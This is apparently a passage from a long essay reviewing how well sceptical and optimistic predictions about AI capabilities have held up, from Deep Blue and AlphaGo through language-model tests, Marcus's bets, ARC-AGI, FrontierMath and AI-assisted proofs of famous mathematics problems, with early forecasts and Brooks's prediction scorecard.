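This looks like the AI effect, since Hofstadter reclassified chess after a machine had done well at it. But he also said he had been wrong, and the machine's success was not his only reason, since it was well known how Deep Blue chose its moves. Kasparov's adviser Frederic Friedel said on the NewsHour that Kasparov, by contrast, saw the machine forming plans and trying to trick him, and thought that calling this number crunching was quibbling over words.

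MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* later asked whether machines could think as well as the smartest people, or whether chess was "not such a deep game after all". A third possibility is that chess demands deep thought from people because they can't examine millions of positions, and much less from a machine that can.

### A hundred years for Go, then ten

After Deep Blue's win, attention shifted to Go, which has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess. It is also hard to tell who is ahead in Go, which has no simple measure like adding up the value of the pieces. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told the New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer". He pointed out that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months of practice.

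In 2014 Rémi Coulom gave a much shorter estimate. His program Crazy Stone, one of the strongest at Go, had just beaten the professional Norimoto Yoda after a four-stone head start. When Wired asked when a program would win without a head start, Coulom said maybe ten years, adding that he didn't like to make predictions.

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. That was 19 years after Hut's remark and less than two years after Coulom's. When DeepMind announced an earlier win over a European champion that January, Coulom told Nature that it was a huge result.

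Both dates were too late, but the reasons given for them held up better. AlphaGo won by using two neural networks rather than by searching faster. One network suggested promising moves, and the other estimated who would win. Its developers trained both on human games and on games the program played against itself, then combined them with a method of searching by random sampling that Coulom had helped to invent. Silver, Huang and colleagues reported in Nature in 2016 that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had. In a sense it zeroed in, as Dreyfus had thought a strong player must, but it did so on digital computers.

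Hut judged how far off success was by how bad the programs were, which is weak evidence of how soon somebody might find a better method. Coulom knew the methods well but expected progress to continue at about the same pace. Seven months after the Wired article, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Maddison, Huang and colleagues, reported that a neural network could predict an expert's next move 55% of the time. That result gave forecasters watching the field good reason to shorten their estimates more than a year before the match.

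The difference between Hut's estimate and Coulom's isn't a revision, because the estimates came from different people. Two people's guesses also don't show what the field believed. Surveys of researchers are better evidence of that, and they have covered both games and translation.

### A test that was supposed to need common sense

Winograd schemas are meant to test whether a machine understands sentences. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a brown suitcase because it is too big, and the machine must answer what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "big" becomes "small". Grammar can't determine the answer, because the two sentences have the same structure. People use what they know about putting objects into containers.

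Hector Levesque proposed the test in 2011, and set it out with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). They wanted questions that nobody could solve by counting which words tend to occur together. For example, they rejected a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were pregnant, since pills can't be pregnant. They did not predict when a machine would pass, but they claimed that one that answered a good set of such questions would very probably be doing something we would call thinking if a person did it.

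At a 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge competition, the best program got 58% right, far below the 90% needed for the prize. By 2019, language models had passed 90% on the standard collection. These models had first learned to predict words in huge amounts of text, and researchers then trained them further on thousands of similar puzzles. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis and Morgenstern, writing with Vid Kocijan and others, accepted that machines had beaten the test but not that they had acquired human common sense.

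There was evidence of a fault in the test, though blaming it may sound like moving the goalposts. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave credit only when a model answered both versions of a sentence correctly. Popular language models then did no better than chance without extra training on such puzzles. Some puzzles also contained clues that had nothing to do with common sense. But in 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4, shown only five worked examples, scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, a larger and harder collection on which people score about 94%.

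Statistics about words turned out to be enough, at least for this test, contrary to what Levesque and colleagues expected. They had in mind simple counts of words that occur together. A large network trained to predict text captures far more than that, including a good deal about which objects fit inside others.

### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more philosophical claim in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. It manages small talk well, but when the other person reports being chased by a bear and asks how to use some sticks as a defence, it can't give useful advice because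 it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

One of the argument's two claims is that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, because meaning is a relation between words and something outside them, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. Like Jefferson's demand for a sonnet written from real emotion, this claim isn't a forecast, because no correct answer from the system could settle it.

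The other claim is about performance, and Bender and Koller illustrated it with tests. They gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and got useless advice. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly. They argued that this problem was beyond any language model trained only on text. This is a negative claim limited to one training method, and a program trained that way could refute it by solving the problem.

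By the time "Climbing towards NLU" was presented in July 2020, a model trained on text alone had already done what the paper said such a model could not. In May, OpenAI had described GPT-3, which was much larger than GPT-2 and also trained only on text. Given a few examples, it added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. That summer, people tried the paper's message asking for help against a bear, and GPT-3 gave sensible suggestions.

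Bender and Koller could reply that the octopus had read only two people's messages, while GPT-3 had read a large part of the internet, including many discussions of bears. That is fair, but it weakens the example, because if enough text can supply useful advice about bears, failing to give that advice doesn't show that a system lacks meaning. Bender still defends the claim about meaning, arguing in interviews and in *The AI Con* (2025), written with Alex Hanna, that readers supply the meaning they find in a chatbot's output.

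### An object on a table

In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that language models would never learn, for example, that pushing a table also moves the object on it. He believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a model as powerful as a "GPT-5000" would not learn it from text.

The claim is unusually clear because it covers models of every size, restricts the method to text, and includes a reason that anyone can check. It failed within a year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and it could answer the question. Almost all the training text for the model behind ChatGPT predated LeCun's interview, so the model had probably not learned the answer from discussions of his example.

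LeCun may have been right that hardly anybody writes down this exact fact. But people write about waiters carrying trays, vases falling when somebody bumps a table, and luggage on trolleys. A model that learns to predict such passages can pick up the pattern they share.

LeCun still thinks that text isn't enough. Speaking to Fridman again in 2024, he calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models had read. He has since founded a company to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves. His wider claim about physical skill may still be true, since answering a question about a table is much easier than clearing one. His example was a poor test of that claim because people can ask and answer the question in words.

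### Five pictures and a hundred dollars

The last case is a bet whose rules both sides agreed in advance. In 2022, image generators such as DALL-E 2 often muddled descriptions with several parts. Given a prompt for a woman with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, the program might put the key in the wrong place or leave it out. Some critics thought fixing this would take a deeper grasp of how the parts of a sentence fit together. The blogger Scott Alexander expected larger models to fix it, and that June he bet $100 against a reader called Vitor.

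They agreed on five descriptions, including the raven and an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. A model had to get at least three of the five right in every detail by 1 June 2025, with ten attempts at each. They named a third person to judge any dispute.

Alexander declared victory after only three months, using images from Google's Imagen. The program wasn't allowed to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers objected to the substitution and disagreed about some details, and he withdrew the claim. In July 2025 he declared victory again in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, using pictures from an image generator that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT in March.

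Vitor's side lost the bet, though by only a couple of months if one ignores the disputed claim of 2022. It is less clear whether their reasoning was wrong, because the rules did not specify how the winning program had to work. OpenAI had built the winning generator into a language model, so it differed from DALL-E 2 in design as well as scale. Someone who had said that better pictures would require better handling of language could reasonably feel vindicated.

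### A narrower method was enough

In most of these cases, the forecaster noticed that people use general understanding to do a task and concluded that a machine would need it too. Narrower methods were enough. Deep Blue combined search with fixed scoring rules, AlphaGo learned from positions in a single game, and the early language models learned to predict text. Hut and Coulom are partial exceptions because they mainly misjudged how soon someone would find a better method.

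People remember these famous cases partly because the claims failed, so the cases can't show how often such claims fail. But they are a reason to ask anyone who makes a new claim what evidence there is that a machine needs the ability in question, apart from the fact that people use it.

Chess turned out to need less understanding than people assumed, since nobody thinks Deep Blue understood anything outside the game. It is harder to tell with language models. Their tasks may also need less understanding than people assumed, or learning to predict text may produce some understanding. If the second is true, the sceptics were right that the tasks required understanding but wrong about how a machine could acquire it.

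Hofstadter has revised both his view of what chess requires and his view of what AI can do. In 1996 he decided that chess didn't require thought. As late as June 2022 he described in the Economist how GPT-3 gave solemn answers to absurd questions, including one about when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time. About a year later he said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. He still disliked GPT-4's attempt to write in his voice, but he no longer dismissed the idea that such systems think.

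## The public record: programming, reasoning and mathematics

People who have doubted AI's abilities in programming and mathematics since 2020 have often named a test score, a deadline or a sum of money. This makes their claims easier to check than the older ones about chess and language, though some of the deadlines have not yet passed.

### Ten thousand lines without a bug

In May 2022 Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as flexible and resourceful as a person, by 2029. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, replied in an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. He offered to bet $100,000 and listed five things he said AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow the plot of a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an arbitrary kitchen, reliably write bug-free programs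 of more than 10,000 lines, or turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk would have won if AI managed any three, but he didn't reply.

Marcus's main reason was that systems that learn from examples get many examples of ordinary situations and few of unusual ones, so they fail in unusual situations, where a person would reason. He also thought nobody knew how to debug a neural network except by trial and error. He doubted that seven years would be enough to invent the missing tools and put them to use, though he didn't consider the problem of rare cases unsolvable.

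Under the claim about code, the AI has to work from a plain-language specification or from conversations with a non-expert, and combining existing libraries doesn't count.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, describes how Anthropic's AI model Claude translated Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. Bun was about 535,000 lines long, and the job took 11 days with one engineer supervising. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), by Engineer's Codex, reports a similar job at GitHub, where one engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work of rebuilding a product in about three and a half months. The rebuilt product had more than 800,000 lines.

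Both programs are more than fifty times as long as Marcus required, but they don't meet his other conditions. Expert programmers supervised both jobs, and each job started from an old program that showed in detail what the new one had to do, rather than from a plain-language description. People chose to write about these two successes, so they don't show how often such jobs fail. Ordinary testing can't prove that a program of this size has no bugs, and few human teams would claim that their own programs have none. *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, a question on the betting site Manifold, leaves out the requirement of no bugs at all because its creator thought it silly and untestable. In mid-2025 bettors gave the milder version an 80% chance.

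Marcus's claim about code is still literally true, and it may never be disproved because he specified "bug-free" code. If he meant that AI couldn't produce large working programs, he was proved wrong well before 2029.

In December 2024 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, accepted a bet from Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. Brundage will pay $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus will pay $2,000 if Brundage wins. The list keeps four of the five tasks from 2022 and drops the cooking task. A panel of judges will decide whether each task is feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has tried it. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the task of translating proofs, Marcus and Brundage suggested a test in which an AI must get 20 out of 20 papers right.

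Brundage wins only if AI achieves at least eight of the ten tasks. Three of the ten are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement, so he needs AI to achieve at least one of those. Marcus could be wrong about films, novels, code and proofs and still win. In an early snapshot of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The forecast on a related question was a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of his proposed tasks before 2030. The number of tasks Brundage needs probably explains why both forecasts were so high.

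In September 2026, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, so this is his opening position rather than a ruling on it.

### Scaling and the MATH benchmark

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions. The best language model they tested solved 6.9%. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones. At this rate, they calculated, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to reach 40%, while GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹². They concluded that scaling alone was impractical and progress would probably need new algorithms.

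Fifteen months later, in June 2022, Google's model Minerva scored 50.3% with 540 billion parameters. Professional forecasters had also expected slower progress. Minerva was built from a model of the same size that scored 8.8%, so the improvement did not come from scale. Its developers trained that model further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, and had it write out its steps, which raised the score to about 34%. The rest of the gain came from generating many answers to each problem and choosing the most common one.

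The 2021 claim was about a method and was arguably right, but anyone who read it as a forecast of scores was badly wrong. The new methods came soon afterwards and were much simpler than a call for new algorithms might suggest.

### Chollet's coloured grids

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the software engineer François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because with enough training data a system can become skilled at almost anything. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle in his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising earlier puzzles helps little.

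The test went unbeaten for five years. In June 2024, when GPT-4o was scoring about 5%, Chollet helped launch a prize of more than $1 million for anyone who could reach 85% under the contest's rules. He thought progress towards AGI had stalled and that larger language models wouldn't restart it. That December OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough but not AGI. He thought o3 worked differently from the models he had criticised.

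A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. Chollet had predicted that o3 might score below 30% on it, and OpenAI's public version of o3 scored about 3%. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. ARC-AGI-3, released a month later, consists of small video games without instructions, and leading models scored below 1% on it at launch.

Work on the second version had begun in 2022, long before o3, which counts against the impression that the standard is raised whenever a machine meets it. Chollet has also said he would stop raising it once AGI arrives, which in his view will be when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. That is more than most critics offer, though it doesn't specify who has to try or for how long.

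Chollet has changed his forecast as well as his test. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had cut his estimate of the time until AGI from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar problems. He had already said that models lacked this ability, so the revision was consistent with his earlier view.

### Long multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

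In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested language models on multiplication. GPT-4 correctly solved 59% of problems with two three-digit numbers and almost none with two four-digit numbers. The researchers concluded that such models match patterns from their training instead of applying a general procedure, and that errors build up as a task gets longer.

The second point is that if a model makes a fatal mistake at each step with probability *ε*, and the mistakes are independent, its chance of getting through *n* steps is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as *n* grows for any fixed *ε* above zero. But the argument doesn't establish how small *ε* can become, and it fails if the model corrects its mistakes. Simon Willison, a software developer, published an arithmetic test with numbers of up to 13 digits in which a later model answered 167 of 169 problems correctly. The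 model interrupted one of its written calculations with "Wait, let me redo this more carefully."

The same arithmetic applies to *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. They gave reasoning models puzzles that can be made steadily harder, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Accuracy was high for small stacks but collapsed to zero as the stacks grew. The researchers suggested that current methods might be running into fundamental barriers. Marcus asked whether this was a knockout blow for language models.

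The puzzle needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves for *n* discs. A model that understood the method perfectly but got one move in a thousand wrong would finish eight discs (255 moves) 77% of the time and twelve discs (4,095 moves) less than 2% of the time. Its accuracy would collapse even though its reasoning was the same at both sizes. Such occasional errors don't explain everything Apple's team saw, because the models also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became very hard, although they had room to write more.

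Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which credited Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen pointed out that the largest stacks needed more text than the models were allowed to write, and that some of the paper's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The unsolvable puzzles are an embarrassing flaw, but the objection about length is weaker, because accuracy had already collapsed on stacks that fitted within the limit. Lawsen later described the reply as partly a joke and admitted that it contained errors.

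Five months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). They asked an ordinary language model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several copies. The barrier therefore applied to a single model writing one long answer, but not to a system built from such models. Apple's team had tested only single models, but much of the press reported its result as a limit on AI.

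### FrontierMath

The research group Epoch AI released the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written several hundred new problems for it and kept nearly all unpublished. The best models solved fewer than 2%. Terence Tao, who holds the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, expected the problems he saw to "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, thought that getting even one right was well beyond the AI of the time.

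A month later OpenAI reported about 25% for o3. The best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

The first jump was smaller than it looked. Eric (2024) started a discussion titled *FrontierMath* on the forum for Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. One participant noted that Epoch had allowed each model one attempt and 10,000 tokens, or word fragments, per problem. Several models had hit the token limit in more than 45% of their answers. Another participant pointed out that about a quarter of the problems were only as hard as those in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and that Tao and Gowers had been talking about the hardest ones. Epoch later found that the version of o3 that OpenAI released solved about 10%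 of the problems, and disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems.

Even so, Tao's forecast was wrong. The hardest tier makes up a quarter of the original benchmark, so a system that solves 94% of all the problems must solve at least 76% of the hardest ones, and reaching that level took 22 months.

Todd also underestimated the pace of progress, despite being more optimistic than most. In August 2025 he predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He gives two reasons. He hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had also set many of his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and a faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued.

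Epoch AI has since published *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a set of problems that nobody had solved, each with a program that can check a proposed answer. By August 2026, according to a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50, mostly less interesting ones. This test is harder than Epoch's last one, but Epoch set the rules beforehand, and solvers could not have simply looked up the answers.

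### Out of reach in August, solved in September

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. AI researchers surveyed at the end of 2024 didn't expect AI to solve such a problem until about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

In June 2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. Its 17 forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance of a date before 2030. The question requires that the AI work independently and that a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publish the proof, so publication delays may have made the median later.

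Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict what followed. According to Todd, Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd gives neither man's remark in full, so it is hard to tell whether Marcus doubted the achievement itself or only the date.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points in a plane that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. The next month, Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported more modest results from First Proof, a test for which ten mathematicians each supplied a problem they had solved but not published. The best of four AI systems solved six of the ten, and Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reported that the four together solved seven. Both articles described what AI could do at the time, and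 neither mentioned the million-dollar problems. The organisers had admitted only publicly available models, which excluded the strongest ones from Google and Anthropic, and a forecast of what was coming next would have needed to take those into account.

In August, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* called the million-dollar problems "as far out of reach for AI as they are for humans". OpenAI had tried its new model, Astra, on them without success. The same article reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, thought more computing power could change that.

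On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to one of them, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for how fluids flow. The proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Brown had been right about computing power, since about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026).

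On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 more open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and 27% solved special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, which some people had thought would be the easiest results for a machine. The paper very roughly estimates the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000, so OpenAI hadn't needed thousands of agents this time. OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected comments from mathematicians that week. Tim Santens had considered one of the results "complete science fiction". Xiaolei Wu had expected such a day to come, but perhaps a year later.

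On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had worked on with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof fills 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

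### What the critics made of it

The prize rules for Navier–Stokes allow an outside force, but many mathematicians cared more about the case without one. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, called the proof's route to the prize a "controversial loophole". The distinction critics drew in September was already in the original statement of the problem. It mattered for about ten weeks, until Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, on the day of the Riemann announcement.

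Other mathematicians told Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, that OpenAI's solution wasn't teaching them much. Mathematicians had told Johnson in June, before any such proof existed, that their work consists largely of choosing good questions and understanding the answers. Someone who held that view beforehand may fairly repeat it afterwards, but it doesn't support the separate claim that AI couldn't find the proofs.

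Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the Riemann proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued against generalising from it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus doubted that current AI could have done it alone. The work also relied on Lean and a library of two million lines of formal mathematics, and medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, an impressive special-purpose feat that changed little elsewhere.

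His point about human guidance isn't new, since the 2024 bet already required "little or no human involvement" for scientific discoveries. It applies much less to the October results, because Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that most of them came from a single prompt. The point about Lean is harder to assess. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. The model presented the rest without one, but it may still have learned to reason by practising with Lean. OpenAI disclosed little about its method, so Marcus (2026) had reason to say, in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, that the system could be either a step towards AGI or a trick confined to mathematics.

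Marcus also says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. That was a good prediction, but it doesn't excuse dismissing Schmidt's claim as "pure fantasy", because anyone who expected mathematics to benefit most had a reason to take Schmidt more seriously.

### Are claims failing faster?

Listed in order, some of the best-known failures seem to come faster and faster:

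| Claim | Made | Overtaken | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess is "uncomputable" in practice (Dreyfus) | 1965 | May 1997 | 32 years |
| Go may take a hundred years (Hut) | July 1997 | March 2016 | 19 years |
| FrontierMath will resist AI for several years (Tao) | November 2024 | September 2026 | 22 months |
| Millennium problems are out of reach (The Decoder) | August 2026 | September 2026 | weeks |

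This pattern is weak evidence, because it would appear even if nothing had sped up. A list of failed claims can include one from August 2026 only if it failed within a few months. Suppose people make such claims every year, and each surviving claim has about a 10% chance of failing in any given year. Of the claims that had failed by now, those made 40 years ago would have taken about nine years to fail on average, those made ten years ago about four, and those made two years ago about one.

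Another problem with the last row of the table is that people could have said at any time since 2000 that AI couldn't solve a Millennium problem, and someone who said so in 2001 was right for 25 years. When AI eventually does something that people said it couldn't, the last person to say so will always look foolish. The entries also differ in kind, because Hut made a forecast about a whole game, whereas The Decoder described the state of affairs at the time.

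Chollet's tests allow a fairer comparison, since the same person designed them for the same purpose. AI took five years to reach about 85% on the first and eleven months to do so on the second. But these are only two cases, and companies were trying much harder by the time the second appeared.

The best evidence comes from lists of problems compiled without regard to what AI had achieved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Such counts depend on when someone records a solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of Erdős's problems changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, though mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier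 and nobody had updated the list. But delays in recording can't explain a jump as large as the one in 2026.

AI progress in mathematics has therefore sped up greatly. Whether negative claims in general now fail sooner is a separate question. To answer it, someone would need to record claims as people make them, including those that don't fail, and compare the share from each year that failed within, say, two years. Claims from 2025 and 2026 can't be included yet because two years haven't passed.

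## Promises that came late and denials that held

A list of failed denials can't show that people generally underestimate AI, because other people were promising too much in the same years. In chess, Herbert Simon promised a machine champion within ten years, and the deadline passed in 1967 without one. David Levy bet that no program would beat him by 1978, and he won. Dreyfus's denial, which set no deadline, failed in 1997.

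### The early optimists

Simon made his chess forecast in a 1957 talk, which he and Allen Newell published the next year. They also expected that within ten years a computer would write music that critics valued and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Chess took nearly forty years, as did the theorem if one counts the Robbins conjecture, a 1930s algebra problem that a program solved in 1996.

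In July 1958 the New York Times cited the US Navy as saying that the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network, would lead to machines able to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence", according to The Conversation. This promise had no deadline, so nobody can say when it failed. But the report also said that a machine able to read and write would be ready in about a year, for $100,000. Reporters had only seen a computer learn to tell left from right after fifty attempts.

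The researcher Luke Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many of the original texts to learn whether such episodes were a reason to discount newer forecasts. He concluded that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it. For example, Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in driving earth-moving equipment and in face-to-face services. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". The Conversation still attributes the forecast to Minsky.

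The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. The second date was 16 years later than the first, though the two forecasts were not about quite the same thing.

Most researchers may not have shared this optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought that machines with adult human intelligence were more than fifty years away. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about the subject. He also found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules in one narrow field.

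Muehlhauser judged that Dreyfus's 1965 report was largely correct in its criticism of the methods of the time. The report's claim that 1960s programming methods would not lead to general intelligence has held up better than its claims about chess.

### Radiologists, driverless cars and code

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed because the number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. That growth is a good reason to reject Hinton's advice, but it doesn't show whether his forecast was wrong, because he predicted how well machines would read scans, and hospitals may need more radiologists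 even if machines read scans better.

Promises about driverless cars did worse. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a chart of twenty predictions that executives had made by 2017. The deadlines for eighteen had passed, and by Brooks's reckoning none of those had come true, even late. The executives had inside knowledge and a reason to sound confident, because their companies were spending heavily on the technology.

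In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be "writing 90% of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant, but Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took him to mean all the code anyone produces. On that reading he was wrong. After six months, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported that companies were using more AI-generated code but that the industry-wide change had not happened.

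Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* more charitably took the forecast to be about Anthropic's own code. Seven months after the forecast, Amodei suggested that the company had reached 90%, but Redwood Research doubted it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool, put the figure at "pretty much 100%" across the company. If Amodei and Cherny were both right, Anthropic met the six-month forecast a little late and the twelve-month forecast a little early.

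At the end of 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The share for the whole industry is harder to establish because companies differ in how much they use AI and what they count as written by it. An engineer may still decide what to build, check the result and throw away bad drafts, so AI can write 90% of the lines without doing 90% of the work. John Gruber had saved Amodei's forecast for a year, expecting to laugh at it, but he concluded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei's only mistake was making it sound too simple.

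### Levy's bet

In August 1968 David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, beat the AI pioneer John McCarthy in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who earned £895 a year, offered to bet £500 that it wouldn't.

The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006) gives his account of what followed. McCarthy and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, each took half the bet. Seymour Papert, who had made fun of Dreyfus's chess, joined later and said he would have bet on five years. By about 1974 the stakes had reached £1,250.

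The bet ended with Levy's match in Toronto in August 1978 against CHESS 4.7, one of the strongest programs of the time. The program could search only a few moves ahead, so Levy made quiet moves whose benefits would come much later. He won by 3½ to 1½, losing only the game in which he experimented with sharp, tactical play. McCarthy sent a cheque and a letter saying he didn't mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, but the best programs relied on brute force.

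After winning his ten-year bet, Levy made another for five years and won that too. By 1984 he could see that the programs were improving seriously, so he stopped betting that none would beat him. He offered a prize instead, which the program Deep Thought won in 1989 by beating him 4–0, the score he had predicted.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space flight. He promised to review them every year until 2050. He gave most events a "no earlier than" year and others a "by" year. He marked a few "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

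In January 2026 Brooks concluded that his predictions had held up "pretty well", though he had been slightly too optimistic overall. For instance, he had hoped that by then someone would have demonstrated a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house. In an August 2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he judged seven more predictions ahead of their target dates and left 19 open.

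One of the seven is that driverless taxis won't operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. The leading company, Waymo, served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to add forty in 2027. To make the test easier for Waymo, Brooks agreed to count taxis that get help from remote staff.

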